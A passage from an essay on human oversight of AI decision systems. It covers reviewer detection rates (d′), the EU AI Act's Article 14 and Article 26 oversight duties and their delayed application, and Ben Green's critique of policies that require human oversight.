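Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who detect half of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the sound cases have a d′ of 1.645. To detect 90% of the errors with the same false alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.93. d′ measures ability separately from caution. If the same reviewers flagged 20% of the sound cases, they would detect about 79% of the errors with no more skill. This is useful to know when a checker has just failed and there is no time to train anyone. A test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases measures d′ to within about 0.5, which is precise enough to reveal a serious shortfall but not a small decline from one year to the next.

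There is little evidence yet that the effect Gan and Gan describe happens at work. They cite the fall in unassisted detection among Polish endoscopists, but acknowledge that the finding doesn't separate a loss of skill from other possible causes. An organisation may also need no human reserve if it can safely stop work until the checker is running again, or if it has a second checker that doesn't fail at the same time.

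### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The law mostly takes the first position. According to epocrates, regulations and liability rules assume that a human is supervising, and insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician. The clearest statement of this assumption is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

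Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

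None of this applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters had evidently noticed the research. But the research gives little reason to think that awareness of the bias is enough. Warnings didn't stop the students in Skitka's experiment from following wrong advice, and training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan. A second person may not help much either, since teams are also prone to the bias. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check.

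Ben Green makes the more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that, on the evidence, people often cannot do what the policies require. Worse, he argued, requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting the algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when it goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

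People sometimes succeed at the oversight that Green says they often can't provide. Physicians kept their right answers in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted them with a wrong one. But they also rejected right advice 61 times. An overseer with that record would satisfy a rule requiring the power to override, even though the resulting decisions would be worse than the AI's own. A regulator would have to ask for the results of the overrides to find this out, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure them.
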